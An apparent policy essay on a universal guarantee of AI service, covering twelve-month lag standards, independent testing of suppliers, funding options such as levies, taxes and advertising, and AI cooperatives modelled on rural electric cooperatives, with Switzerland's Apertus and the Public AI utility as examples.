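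A guarantee defined by a test score is open to every supplier, but it doesn't rise as models improve. On the science test that Epoch AI tracked, the costs of a supplier required to reach a fixed score would have fallen 750-fold in less than 18 months, while its customers' guarantee stayed the same.

Whatever the test, the regulator should run it on the service people actually receive. DSIT reports that British broadband suppliers sometimes believed a home could get adequate wireless service when the signal was too weak or the network's capacity too low. An AI supplier could also overstate its service, by mistake or deliberately, if it submitted its best model for testing but sent most of the public's questions to a smaller one. Testers could guard against this by using ordinary accounts at busy times, without telling the supplier.

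A list of tasks the service must perform comes closest to the purpose of a guarantee. A law might require the service to explain a letter from a landlord or tax office and draft a reply in the user's own language, help with school mathematics, and complete a benefits application. Testers could give the service 100 real letters, with names removed, and require at least 95 of its replies to be free of serious errors. They would need new letters each year, because suppliers would soon tune their models to the old ones.

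Such a list would also help officials set the quantity, since they could estimate how many tokens a household needs for these tasks each month. The best design probably combines a task list, an allowance large enough to complete the tasks, and a maximum lag to raise the standard over time. Britain's guarantee also combines several measures, and its limit on sharing is similar to a limit on how many people use one AI chip at peak times.

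### Universal basic compute

Sam Altman's "universal basic compute" is a quota set as a share of computing power rather than a fixed amount. On a podcast quoted by TechSpot, he imagined people using their share of GPT-7's computing power, reselling it or donating it to cancer research. He gave no further detail. In a February 2025 essay, quoted in Kowatek's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits that AI’s benefits may not be widely* (2025), he suggested a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI.

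A guaranteed share of computing power keeps up with supply better than a fixed quota. Suppose a company reserves a fifth of its computing power for the public. If its total capacity doubles and the population stays the same, each person's portion doubles without a new law. But that portion is only as good as the company's model, and it loses value if a rival's model becomes much better.

If people can resell their slice, someone who needs rent money more than AI could sell it, probably to a business. That may well be the better choice for them, and allowing it respects their judgement. But if most poor people sold their slices, the scheme would become a basic income with an unpredictable value, and the gap in AI use would remain. Congress barred schools and libraries from reselling the discounted services they receive under U.S. Code section 254.

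Altman has since moved further towards ownership. The newsletter writer Weeks quoted him in 2026 as favouring "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". A share in a company may pay a dividend, but it doesn't guarantee its owner any AI service.

A generous quota also uses electricity. Crowcroft and colleagues argue that a right to AI must come with limits on energy use, or today's users will leave later generations to bear the consequences. To show how demand could grow, they imagine 1.47 billion phones each sending 60 AI requests a second at peak times, or 88 billion a second in total. The assumption is extreme, but unlimited free use would give people little reason to limit their requests.

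### A twelve-month lag over two years

Suppose a law requires that, from January 2027, the public service be no more than twelve months behind the best public model. A regulator measures this by counting how many of 100 realistic tasks a model completes. Suppose also that companies release new models only on the first day of January and July, and that the best public model completed 30 tasks in January 2026 and 40 in July 2026.

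| Date | Best public model | Legal minimum | Public service | Gap between best and public service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 50 | 30 | 45 | 5 |
| July 2027 | 62 | 40 | 45 | 17 |
| January 2028 | 75 | 50 | 65 | 10 |
| July 2028 | 75 | 62 | 65 | 10 |
| January 2029 | 90 | 75 | 75 | 15 |

The public service starts with a model that completes 45 tasks, well above the minimum. The supplier can keep that model throughout 2027, even though the best public model improves from 50 tasks to 62. In January 2028 the minimum rises to 50, so the supplier has to upgrade. It chooses a model that completes 65 tasks and keeps it until January 2029, when the minimum reaches 75.

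The law limits the delay in months, but the delay's effect on users depends on which tasks the service can't do. In late 2027, it fails at 17 tasks that the best public model can complete. If one of them is finding an illegal clause in a lease, tenants who rely on the free service are at a disadvantage. When models improve faster, a twelve-month delay leaves more tasks that the service can't do.

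Suppose no better model is released in July 2028, but the leading company has built one that completes 85 tasks and keeps it for internal use. The measured gap stays at 10, while the gap with the best model in existence is 20. Withholding the model also means that the minimum in July 2029 would be 75 instead of 85. A supplier of the public service that also builds frontier models could therefore lower its future obligations by delaying a release, although it would lose sales.

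By January 2029 the best model completes 90 of the 100 tasks, so the regulator will soon need a harder test. Whoever writes that test will greatly influence the standard.

### Conditions that the telephone did not need

A minimum level of AI service also needs rules about how the assistant behaves, because an AI supplier answers the user's questions itself, while a telephone company only carries conversations between other people.

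Privacy matters more when people depend on a public service for help with debts, illness or benefits. A law could bar the supplier from using these conversations for advertising, require the user's permission before training on them, and prevent the agency that pays for the service from seeing them. Otherwise, someone who asked whether they had claimed a benefit correctly might reveal their own mistake to that agency.

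Political neutrality is harder to define. Under the Council of the European Union text, the proposed Digital Networks Act would keep internet providers' duty to treat all traffic equally, regardless of sender or content. An assistant can't follow such a rule, because every answer includes some facts and leaves out others. Testers could ask matching questions about rival parties and compare the accuracy, tone and refusals. But a government with the power to certify neutrality could use that power to punish answers it disliked. It would be safer to publish the test results, forbid officials from ordering changes to political answers, and let users choose between suppliers.

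An assistant may also serve someone other than its user. South Korea's consortia include banks, card companies and shopping sites, and a resident who asks which loan to take should know if a partner would profit from the answer. Suppliers should at least have to disclose payments meant to influence answers, and banning them would be better. The European proposal would give subsidised phone and internet customers free alerts about unusual use and a way to switch off billing by other companies. Agents that can buy things could have similar protections, such as a spending limit and a requirement to ask the user before each large purchase.

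The risk of dangerous uses is the clearest reason not to define the guaranteed level of service by capability alone. If Claude Mythos, which only approved organisations can use, counted as the "best public model", a twelve-month rule could require suppliers to offer everyone its capabilities a year later. The law should therefore measure the twelve-month lag against models that anyone can buy, such as Claude Fable, with their safeguards on.

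Safeguards can also block legitimate work, so the law needs a way to grant exceptions. Congress faced a simpler version of this problem when it subsidised internet access for schools. Under section 254 of Title 47 of the U.S. Code, a school that wants the discount must block obscene images and child pornography, but an authorised person may turn the filter off for an adult doing genuine research. The same section requires schools to monitor what pupils do online, so a subsidy meant to widen access also brought surveillance. For AI, an independent body could hear appeals from people refused a restricted tool or cut off for misuse.

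### Who should set the standard?

Legislators answer to voters, and American courts are most likely to accept limits that Congress wrote itself. But legislators can promise a high level of service and then provide too little money for it, or favour companies in their own districts. They are also slow. If the European Union adopts the Commission's timetable, the scope of universal service may not change for eight years.

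A regulator has the staff to run tests and can act faster, but it relies on suppliers for much of its information and may prefer a level they can easily meet. It can also greatly change a guarantee by interpreting it. Ofcom's decision on Starlink removed tens of thousands of premises from the count without changing the 10 Mbps standard. The decision was reasonable, since most of the households affected can now buy a faster service than the guarantee offers.

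Suppliers are the first to know what their models can do and what the models cost to run, and they are already proposing standards. OpenAI's Lehane wants a right to AI to begin with "a strong baseline for everyone", but doesn't specify what that baseline would include. The scope of the right is also unclear. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper* describes the company's April 2026 proposal as a right for schools. OpenAI asked for comments, and its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports more than 400 responses. But a supplier that sets the standard can choose a level that its own cheapest model meets and its rivals' models don't.

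An elected board of users would know which everyday tasks the service fails at. Each user could have one vote, as in an electric cooperative. If turnout were low, a well-organised group could win the seats and press for the AI to give the group's preferred answers on immigration or abortion. Even a fairly elected board could neglect people who speak a minority language, because the majority would have no reason to notice that the service worked badly for them.

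Dividing the work among several bodies would make the standard harder to manipulate. The legislature could set the list of tasks, the conditions and a limit on the allowance. A regulator could publish test results every year, including results for each language. Suppliers would provide data but have no vote, and an elected board could demand a review or propose a new task. The law would also need a default for when officials do nothing. If the regulator missed its deadline, the lag rule would raise the minimum automatically until the review was complete.

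## Who would pay?

South Korea's budget is the best available guide to the cost of a guaranteed level of AI, because it includes both a sum of money and a number of users. The government proposed 250 billion won for about 10 million daily users, or 25,000 won a year per user. That is $19 at about 1,320 won to the dollar, the rate in 이데일리's *강달러에도 반도체 네고…환율 연저점 또 낮추나[외환브리핑]* (2026). The same service for 100 million daily users in the United States would cost about $1.9 billion a year. That is less than a quarter of the $8.45 billion the USF paid out in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund Contribution Base* (2026).

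The estimate is rough, because nobody yet knows how many Koreans will use the service or how much of the cost the companies will bear. A hundred million daily users would be only about three in ten Americans, and serving all 340 million at the same rate would cost about $6.4 billion.

### What agents would add

According to 김 (2026), in *[현장] 정부, 이용자 많은 '모두의 AI'에 GPU 더 준다*, the Korean ministry plans to spend 170 billion won on renting chips, 30 billion on helping the three consortia run their services, and 50 billion on developing agents. Only the spending on chips has to rise in proportion to the computing each person uses. The table scales that spending up for 100 million Americans and holds the other costs at $0.6 billion. The last two columns apply Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a given level of performance falls thirteenfold a year.

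| Computing per person | Yearly bill now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the Korean budget | $1.9 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Ten times as much | $13.5 billion | $1.6 billion | $0.7 billion |
| A hundred times as much | $129 billion | $10.5 billion | $1.4 billion |

At the speeds Nam assumed for Korea, the first row covers about ten minutes of writing by a model each day, the second an hour and a half by an agent, and the third 16 hours by an agent. The three bills come to about $15, $104 and $1,000 a year for each of 130 million households. The largest is probably too low, because it would require two million of Nvidia's B200 chips, and renting that many would push up the price.

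The last two columns seem to show even the expensive version becoming affordable within two years, but only on the assumption that people keep using today's AI. If the law required the public service to stay within twelve months of the best public model, the supplier would have to replace its model as better ones appeared. Suppose a new model does a piece of work for $13, and a year later another model can do it equally well for $1. If every new generation starts at $13, the price of work at the year-old standard will stay at $1, a thirteenth of the frontier price, instead of falling each year.

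### Where the money could come from

| Source | Who bears the cost in the end | How steady the money is | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Taxpayers, mostly richer ones | Broad base, but Congress can cut the sum each year | Work and saving, a little |
| Levy on AI companies' revenue | Mostly their customers, partly their owners | Growing, but hard to define | Favours bundled, in-house and foreign AI |
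| Charge per token | Heavy users | Needs constant adjustment | Penalises small, cheap models |
| Charge per chip | Everyone who uses the computing | Follows construction booms | Favours building data centres abroad |
| Cloud and data-centre contributions | Businesses that rent computing, then their customers | Large, but could swing with investment | Favours firms that own their machines |
| Cross-subsidy within a supplier | Paying subscribers | Lasts until a rival undercuts it | Favours large, established suppliers |
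| Advertising | Buyers of the advertised goods, and users through their attention and data | Falls in recessions | The answers |
| Public loans | Users, through fees | Steady if users can pay | Favours equipment over daily running costs |
| Public stake in AI companies | Existing shareholders, or taxpayers if the government buys the shares | Follows AI profits | The government's judgement as a regulator |

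General taxation is the simplest of these, and South Korea has chosen it for most of the public's share. It spreads the cost most widely and does fairly little economic damage per dollar raised. According to the Congressional Research Service, some people want to finance the Universal Service Fund this way too, partly because Congress would watch the spending more closely. Critics answer that carriers plan their networks around money that doesn't depend on a yearly budget.

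That objection is weaker for AI than for rural networks. A carrier that loses its subsidy is left with cables it can't move, whereas an AI supplier can rent its chips to someone else. Users face more risk than suppliers, because an AI allowance could end as suddenly as the Affordable Connectivity Program's discounts did when Congress declined to add money. Congress could reduce the risk by funding several years at once. It could also use the proceeds of radio spectrum auctions, another option the Congressional Research Service describes for the USF, but auction proceeds arrive irregularly and suit a start-up cost better than a monthly allowance.

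### Charging AI companies

Frazier's AI Access Fund would charge large frontier model providers a share of their revenue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a similar charge when he spoke to Axios in 2025. He called it a "token tax", but his example was a levy of about 3% on the revenue from each use of a model.

If the companies covered had $100 billion of American revenue, a levy of 1.9% would pay for the basic service. With ten times the computing per person, the rate would be 13.5%, and with a hundred times, the service would cost more than the companies' entire American revenue. The companies' customers would probably pay most of the levy, as phone customers do now. Many of those customers are businesses, so the levy would also raise the prices of other goods and services.

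Deciding what counts as AI revenue would be harder than setting the rate. A software company may add an assistant to a $50 office subscription without charging separately for it. A search company may use AI to write its answers but earn its money from advertisements. A bank that runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines buys no AI service, and an AI company that keeps its best model for its own staff has no sales of it to report. Few companies would rearrange their business to escape a 2% levy, but many would at 13.5%, and the contribution base could shrink as it did for telephone service.

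A charge on each token avoids the question of revenue, but it becomes a larger share of the price as models get cheaper. At $1 per million tokens, it would add 10% to the price of a model that costs $10 per million. If competition cut that price to 77 cents, the same charge would more than double what the customer paid. It would also fall hardest on the small, cheap models that people with little money are most likely to use. And a token isn't a standard unit like a kilowatt-hour. Each company decides how its models split text, so a company could cut its bill by using longer tokens.

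A government could charge for advanced chips, which are easier to count than AI sales because few companies make them. But it can't easily tell whether a chip runs a chatbot, forecasts the weather or screens new drugs. The charge would therefore make every use of computing more expensive and give companies a reason to build their next data centre in another country. Its main advantage is that it would also cover banks and AI companies that use models privately, which a levy on sales would miss.

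### The clouds and the data centres

Congress has so far discussed charging these companies for a different purpose. On 8 October 2026, Keith reported that former FCC officials and broadband advocates saw contributions from cloud providers and "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest data centres, as a possible way to rescue the USF. They argue that these businesses depend on broadband networks and should help pay for them.

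Telephone companies have made the same case for years. In *To Achieve Universal Service, It's Time for a Change*, AT&T executive Rhonda Johnson argued that companies such as Meta and Google should contribute to the Universal Service Fund, and that the reformed fund should restore the broadband discount that had just expired (Johnson, 2024). AT&T has a financial interest in this argument, since it pays into the fund and would pay a smaller share if others joined, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

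Representatives Randy Feenstra, a Republican, and Teresa Leger Fernandez, a Democrat, introduced a bill along these lines in June 2025. Broadband Breakfast (2025) reported that it would give the FCC 18 months to write rules making both broadband companies and "edge providers" contribute. Edge providers offer services over the internet, such as search engines and cloud computing. The Congressional Research Service thinks the debate may also extend to data-centre operators.

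This money would go to the USF's existing programmes, so none of it would buy AI. It could still help people who can't use AI because they have no internet connection. But an AI fund would then compete with the USF for money from many of the same companies. Congress would already have charged them once, and they would object, with some reason, to paying again.

The FCC might try to collect the money under existing law. In 2007 an appeals court let it charge internet phone companies because carrying data was a "component" of what they sold. The court reached that result by deferring to the agency, which courts no longer do. The Congressional Research Service says the FCC might have to make the argument separately for each kind of edge provider.

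How Congress measured the contribution would matter as much as who paid it. Some telephone companies want large platforms to pay according to the traffic they send. The Internet Society's *Reforming Contributions to Universal Service* (2023) argues that such fees would undermine equal treatment of internet traffic, could make the internet more expensive for everyone, and would mainly benefit the biggest telephone companies. Traffic fees would also collect almost nothing from most AI services, although a chatbot may use far more computing than a video service. A 375-word answer is roughly two kilobytes of text, while an hour of high-definition video can be two gigabytes, a million times as much.

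### Paying customers and advertisers

A government could avoid raising money by requiring each supplier to offer a free service and recover the cost from its paying customers. Several AI companies already do this by choice. The cost to each subscriber depends on how many free users there are for each paying one. If a free user costs $19 a year to serve and a supplier has ten of them per subscriber, it has to recover $190 a year from each subscriber. That is nearly $16 a month out of a $20 subscription, which also has to cover the cost of serving the subscriber.

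If one supplier had to serve some users for free and recover the cost from its paying customers, a rival with no free users could easily undercut it. The government could impose the duty on every supplier in proportion to its sales, but then a small new company would have to run a free national service before it had many customers. Letting that company pay into a common fund instead would solve this problem, but it would turn the cross-subsidy into a levy. Under any of these arrangements, a supplier that earns nothing from free users has a reason to give them slower service or a weaker model.

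South Korea allows companies to run ads in their specialised and advanced services, according to 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*. The companies may also use people's data to improve the service, with consent or after removing identifying details.

Advertising could plausibly cover the cost of a chatbot, which is $19 a year for each daily user, or about five cents a day. If advertisers pay one cent per view, five advertisements a day would be enough. An agent that needs ten times the computing costs 37 cents a day, and few people would put up with 37 advertisements. An agent also works while its user is doing something else, so nobody would see the advertisements. Advertisers would instead want to pay to influence the agent's choice of hotel or insurance policy. A public service ought to ban paying to influence answers, but the ban would remove the most valuable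 thing the supplier could sell.

Advertising also raises the least money from the people the scheme is meant to help. Advertisers pay more to reach people with money to spend, so a supplier that depends on advertising will care less about poor users and about languages whose speakers are mostly poor.

### Why loans suited power lines

The REA's subsidy was cheap because borrowers repaid nearly all the money. That depended on the loans paying for power lines, which lasted for decades and brought in fees every month. A cooperative could therefore repay slowly, and the line would still carry power if the cooperative failed.

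Inference is used up as soon as the model has answered, so borrowing for it means paying for this year's use for years afterward. If the government borrowed $1.9 billion every year to pay for the basic service, and repaid each loan over 25 years at 3% interest, its repayments would reach about $2.7 billion a year. It would then be paying more for past use than the service costs each year, and would still need to borrow for the current year.

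The chips are more like a power line, because someone can buy them once and use them for several years. But newer chips soon do the same work more cheaply, so a lender would be unwise to offer a 25-year loan for them. Repaying the same amount over five years would make each year's payments much larger.

| Yearly payment for each $1,000 borrowed | At 6% | At 3% | Saving from the cheap loan |
|---|---|---|---|
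| Power line, 25 years | $78 | $57 | 27% |
| Chips, 5 years | $237 | $218 | 8% |

Cheap credit, the REA's main subsidy, lowers the cost of chips much less than it lowered the cost of power lines, because most of each payment on a chip loan is principal, which a low interest rate can't reduce. The lender also has worse collateral, because the chips in a failed data centre lose value every month.

Loans make more sense for the parts of an AI system that last. A data centre's building, grid connection and fibre line can all outlast several generations of chips, so a public lender could finance them on long terms and the chips on short ones. The borrower would still need fees from customers to repay the loans. Lending can therefore lower the cost of AI for people who can afford to pay something, but it can't replace a subsidy for people who can't.

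### A public stake

A government could instead own shares in AI companies and spend the income on access. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year to a fund for American adults. The fund would pay out money and shares, which people could use for anything.

A stake is appealing because its income would rise as AI became more profitable, which is also when access to AI might matter most. But the fund would have to be large. If it could safely spend 4% of its value each year, it would need about $47 billion to pay for the basic service and about $340 billion for the version with ten times the computing. Young companies usually reinvest their profits instead of paying dividends, so in the early years the fund might have to sell shares to raise cash. A fall in the price of AI shares would then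 cut everyone's allowance.

Who pays depends on how the government gets the shares. If it buys them, taxpayers provide the money and take the risk. If it requires companies to issue them, existing shareholders lose part of what they own, and future investors will take that into account before investing. A government that relied on income from the shares would also have a reason to regulate the companies less strictly.

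### The objections

Sanyal argues that technology companies would pass a charge on to consumers and might invest less in new services. They probably would pass it on, but that is a poor reason to prefer the broadband charge she recommends, because consumers would pay that too. The choice should depend on which consumers would pay. A levy on AI would fall mainly on heavy users, while a broadband charge would also fall on families that use the internet for homework and have never paid for AI.

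The worry about investment is more justified, particularly at the higher rates. Under Frazier's plan, however, the Treasury would spend the levy on AI from certified companies, so a company that paid 40% of the levy and supplied 40% of the allowances would get all its money back and bear only the cost of running the models. Companies that paid in but attracted few allowance holders would lose money. According to the Congressional Research Service, edge providers also say that they already invest heavily in network infrastructure and that their revenue may not be stable or predictable. The first point is a fair reply to a bill for broadband but has little bearing on a fund for AI. The second applies fully to AI, so a fund that promised a fixed allowance would need a reserve.

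Fiscal conservatives object that the present system hides its cost. Patricia Moloney Figliola of the Congressional Research Service notes in *The Universal Service Fund and Related FCC Broadband Programs* (Figliola, 2025) that critics call the charge a "hidden tax". An AI levy that customers paid through higher software prices would be even harder to see. Congress could partly answer the objection by voting on the rate and capping the total, which would also put the fund on firmer legal ground. Paying for the program from general taxation would answer it completely.

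Others would rather spend the existing money better. In comments to the congressional working group, ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, argued that broadband reaches nearly everywhere and that people stay offline because of price or lack of interest. It wanted Congress to cut unnecessary spending and move the money to where it helps consumers most. Two fifths of what the High Cost programme received in 2025 would cover the basic AI service for 100 million people. But rural carriers still have to maintain their networks, and some took on building commitments in return for that support. Congress could not move so much at once without breaking its promises.

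The most awkward objection for supporters is that free chatbots already exist, so much of the $1.9 billion would buy people something they can get for nothing. Lifeline and E-Rate have likewise subsidised customers who would have paid anyway. A narrower scheme would waste less. Giving Lifeline's 8 million subscribers ten times the Korean level of computing, enough for an agent to do some real work, would cost about $1.1 billion a year. Congress would hardly need a new levy for that. It could pay from general taxation and measure whether people used the agents before deciding on a larger programme.

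## Could users own their AI supplier, as farmers owned their power lines?

A subsidy pays for AI that somebody else owns. The farmers who formed electric cooperatives could also vote on who ran their supplier, which Lifeline subscribers have never been able to do. Whether AI users could do the same depends on which part of the service they tried to own, because some parts cost about $2,000 and others cost tens of millions of dollars.

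### From the chip to the chatbot

The chip prices and model adaptation time below come from a white paper on rural AI cooperatives in the newsletter lesaker. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, estimate the cost of training Apertus, Switzerland's public model. Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) gives the cost of running it as a free public service. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* describes the application, a prototype called Alpha Chat.

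| Layer | What it takes | Who could realistically own it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | About $2,000 for a strong consumer card, $27,000 to $40,000 for a data-centre chip | Anyone can buy them, but few companies can make them |
| Data centre | One server for a small model, nearly 11,000 chips in Switzerland's Alps supercomputer | A cooperative for the first, a government for the second |
| Training a model | $36 million to $100 million of computing for Apertus | A country or a group of countries |
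| Adapting a trained model | Hours on a single chip | A cooperative or a university |
| Inference | About $124,000 for three months, to serve 2,500 people at once | A large cooperative, a city or a group of universities |
| Application | Seven weeks for a prototype | Almost any competent group |

A cooperative would buy chips from a manufacturer and own them, as farmers bought and owned wire. Governments already buy many chips, but mostly for science. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) notes that the US National AI Research Resource pools publicly funded computing power. The resource serves researchers, so someone who wants help with a letter from the tax office can't use it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. A consortium will first plan it, with a report due by January 2027.

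Inference looks like the most promising layer for a cooperative. At the rate Public AI reports, a year of computing for 2,500 people at once would cost about $500,000, though the 2,500 is a target rather than a measured load. Few people use a chatbot at the same moment, so if the cooperative had 20 members for each of those places, its 50,000 members would each pay about $10 a year. Staff and insurance would add to that, and agents would use far more computing.

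### What Switzerland built

Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed the language model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. It has 70 billion parameters, and its makers trained it on 15 trillion tokens using 4,096 chips. According to *Apertus* (2026), the training text covered about 1,800 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English. The team published its data and methods, and removed more than 2.5 million documents whose owners had opted out of AI training.

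The estimate of $36 million to $100 million leaves out salaries. About 20 researchers worked mainly on Apertus for six months, and about 80 other people contributed. They had a supercomputer that the country had already paid for. A small rich country can clearly do this, but a rural cooperative could not.

Apertus was well behind the best models when it came out. It scored 69.6% on a general knowledge test where GPT-5 scored more than 92%. That puts it roughly level with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, which was almost three years old by then. Version 1.5 can also handle images and audio. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the project aims to provide trustworthy AI that others can build on, not to compete with frontier models.

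Some users want a model they can run themselves. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a company. Bajour, a news site in Basel, runs it in its own newsroom to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Both gain privacy and control, and neither needs the most capable model.

Apertus is publicly funded, but the Swiss public does not control it. The team wrote a charter of eleven principles to guide the model's answers and surveyed about 140 residents, who on average agreed with 97% of it. But Sanders and Schneier report that the scientists deliberately kept the project independent of political institutions. This protects it from ministers who might want to change its answers, but also leaves Swiss voters with less say over Apertus than they have over a public water company.

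Other governments have found training harder to sustain. Singapore trained the first versions of its SEA-LION models from scratch, but the recent ones are mostly adapted from Google and Alibaba models. European countries split their computing among many national models, and none had enough to reach the frontier. Twenty institutions are now working together on OpenEuroLLM, which has more than 10 million chip-hours, about as much as Apertus used. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) describes a coalition of more than 200 organisations that wants to go further and develop frontier models jointly, though this is still only a plan.

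### Why a free download is not enough

If training is too expensive, a cooperative can start with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues argue that this solves only part of the problem. Anyone with an ordinary computer can run and improve a free spreadsheet program, but a large model's parameters are "inert" until someone supplies chips, engineers and an interface. They compare this to a library whose books are free, but which is so vast that only people who can pay a private guide can find them.

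Their second point is that an open model improves more slowly because its users are scattered across many hosts, which seldom pool what they learn. A company with a popular chatbot sees what millions of people ask and where the answers fail.

Companies can also stop supplying open models. Meta's licence for its Llama models lets the company revoke permission to use them, and Llama 4 will reportedly be the last of the family. Alibaba withdrew the free version of its Qwen coding tool in April 2026. Tan and colleagues therefore want governments to pay for inference and continuing improvement as well as initial training. Universities, national laboratories, non-profits or public utilities would host the models and be accountable to the public for them.

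A sceptic could reply that commercial hosts already run open models cheaply. Tan and colleagues answer that those hosts and licences may not last. They are right to worry about future models, because nobody can download a model that its maker never releases. Their case is weaker for existing models, because a cooperative using a permissively licensed model can move it to another host if prices rise, which a ChatGPT customer can't do.

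They also address the objection that public technology projects are slow, wasteful and easy for special interests to capture. Their examples of success, which include GPS and the Hubble telescope, show that public bodies can do such work, but not how often they fail. Their more modest suggestion is to redirect money that governments already spend on AI, which would at least limit the cost of failure.

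### A public service on borrowed computers

Joshua Tan, the paper's first author, is product lead of the Public AI Inference Utility, the closest existing project to what the paper proposes. The utility, run as a project of the non-profit Metagov, lets anyone use Apertus and other public models for free. Mozilla and two other non-profits fund it. Users in Switzerland and Singapore can help decide the standing instructions the model receives with every question, according to Public AI's *About the Inference Utility*.

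Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* reports that partners set aside 115,000 chip-hours for the service's launch month, equivalent to about 160 chips running day and night. More than 15,000 people used the service in its first week. Two months later, volunteers recorded 1,534 active users in Public AI's *meeting 2025-11-10* (2025), but called the number unreliable. One said most people she had spoken to didn't know the service existed. By comparison, South Korea's free service has a budget for 10 million users a day.

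Public AI depends on computing from donors, including public supercomputing centres and Amazon Web Services (AWS), who could stop donating. It fills a real gap because, as AWS points out, public model makers publish their weights but don't run a service for everyday use. Public AI has said it will explore advertising and paid subscriptions, which would make it more like the companies it is meant to be an alternative to.

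Working AI cooperatives are harder to find. Sanders and Schneier report that supporters of Apertus have founded one, the Swiss Public Inference Utility. Data cooperatives, whose members pool personal data and control its use, are much discussed, but Hypha, a technology cooperative that would like more of them, calls real examples "sparse" in *The Other AI*.

### Buying wholesale

An AI cooperative could buy access to several companies' models and resell it to members at cost, without running a model itself. Electric cooperatives already buy much of their power. According to Smith, they generate 5% of American electricity and deliver 13%, so they buy at least three fifths of what they deliver. Members of an AI cooperative would get the best models on the market, and their board could bargain over price and privacy, but it could not decide how the models were trained or when a company withdrew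 one.

A wholesale buyer of electricity pays less than a household does, but Tan and colleagues report that a programmer who uses the best coding models through independent tools pays several times as much as one who subscribes directly to the company that makes them. A cooperative that bought AI by the token could therefore charge more than the retail price, unless it was big enough to negotiate. The US government got half-price usage from OpenAI, but it had 23 million eligible employees.

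The early electric cooperatives could bargain by threatening to build their own power plant with REA financing, and an open-weight model could give an AI cooperative similar leverage. If its supplier raised prices, the cooperative could move its members' routine work to its own server, at least the work the open model does well.

Schneider, in *An inference cooperative for academic AI*, proposes that universities share a cooperative that would run a range of open models without training its own, first on rented servers and later on its own. Software would send each question to the least wasteful model that could answer it well. Schneider expects the cost per user to match or beat recent university deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, but he had AI tools produce the financial models and says he can't fully stand behind them. He also warns that whoever runs the model may be liable for what it tells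 a student in distress, a problem that electric cooperatives don't have in this form. A group that bought access in bulk instead of running models might be able to leave more of that risk with the seller.

The more specific rural plan in lesaker calls for a server with two consumer graphics cards, which would serve about 60 professional users. It would cost $75,000 to $95,000 in the first year and $30,000 to $40,000 a year after that. The white paper compares this with more than $120,000 a year for commercial AI, but that figure assumes a price of $150 to $200 per user per month. Sixty ordinary $20-a-month subscriptions would cost $14,400 a year, less than half of the cooperative's running costs. A cooperative this small would not save money for people who just want a chatbot, but it makes sense for very heavy users, or for a clinic or school that must keep its records in the building.

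### Months behind, or years

A cooperative's power line carried the same electricity as a line in the city. An AI cooperative that runs its own model can't promise its members AI as good as what is available elsewhere, and the size of the gap depends on whose model it chooses.

Schneider describes open models as often just months behind the frontier. Many of them come from Chinese and European labs, though a cooperative that ran them on its own servers would send those labs no data. If they stayed that close, they would meet a rule that the public service be no more than twelve months behind. The first version of Apertus would have fallen far short of that standard, judging by its general knowledge score. For now, a cooperative has to choose between a nearly current model from a large company and a fully public one that is years older.

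The best open models may also be too big for a small cooperative's server. By lesaker's figures, a compressed model with 70 billion parameters needs about 40 gigabytes of memory, which fits on two consumer cards. At the same ratio, a model the size of SK Telecom's, which has 688 billion parameters, would need about 400 gigabytes, or 17 such cards. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes a licence to use a model from the means to run it.

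Unlike the owners of a power line, an AI cooperative would also have to test and install a new model perhaps twice a year to stay only a few months behind the leading models.

### Who votes in an electric cooperative?

Even if an AI cooperative overcame all this, its members would still have to govern it, and the record of the electric cooperatives is discouraging. Smith cites a 2016 study which found that in more than 70% of cooperatives' elections, fewer than 10% of members voted. Even off-year city elections usually have turnout of at least 20%. In a cooperative with 20,000 members and 8% turnout, 801 votes, or about 4% of the membership, are enough to elect a director in a two-way race.

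Some cooperative boards make it hard for members to vote directors out. At Citizens Electric in Missouri, the board appoints a committee that votes on behalf of members who have signed a proxy, which stays in force until the member cancels it. Middle Georgia EMC, which covers seven counties, held its 2025 election at one church for 90 minutes midweek, and all three directors won unopposed. In 2009, a sitting director of a Kentucky cooperative faced a challenger for the first time in the cooperative's 71-year history. Boards also don't look much like their members. A 2021 study of twelve Southern states found that 93% of directors were white, compared with 56% of the region's population.

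The REA taught the rule of one vote per member, but many cooperatives give one vote to each meter. A family of four therefore has one vote, while a business with several meters may have several.

Members have even less influence over where their power comes from. Local cooperatives often buy it under wholesale contracts from a larger cooperative that they own jointly. The local boards choose the larger cooperative's board, so members have only an indirect vote. The larger cooperatives make commitments that can outlast any director. Cooperatives wholly own 19 coal plants with no retirement date, and in 2021 coal supplied 32% of their power, compared with about 20% nationally. Smith argues that accountable boards would have switched to cheaper sources sooner.

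The cooperatives' trade association, the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association, told the Department of Energy in 2010 that cooperatives are "inherently self-regulating" because the customers own them. The low turnout makes that hard to accept as it stands. High bills, though, are weak evidence of bad management, because cooperatives own 42% of the country's distribution lines and deliver 13% of its electricity, nearly five times as much line for each unit of power as other suppliers have. Cooperatives also paid no income tax, so until 2022 they couldn't claim the tax credits that helped private utilities build wind and solar plants. That explains at least some of their use of coal.

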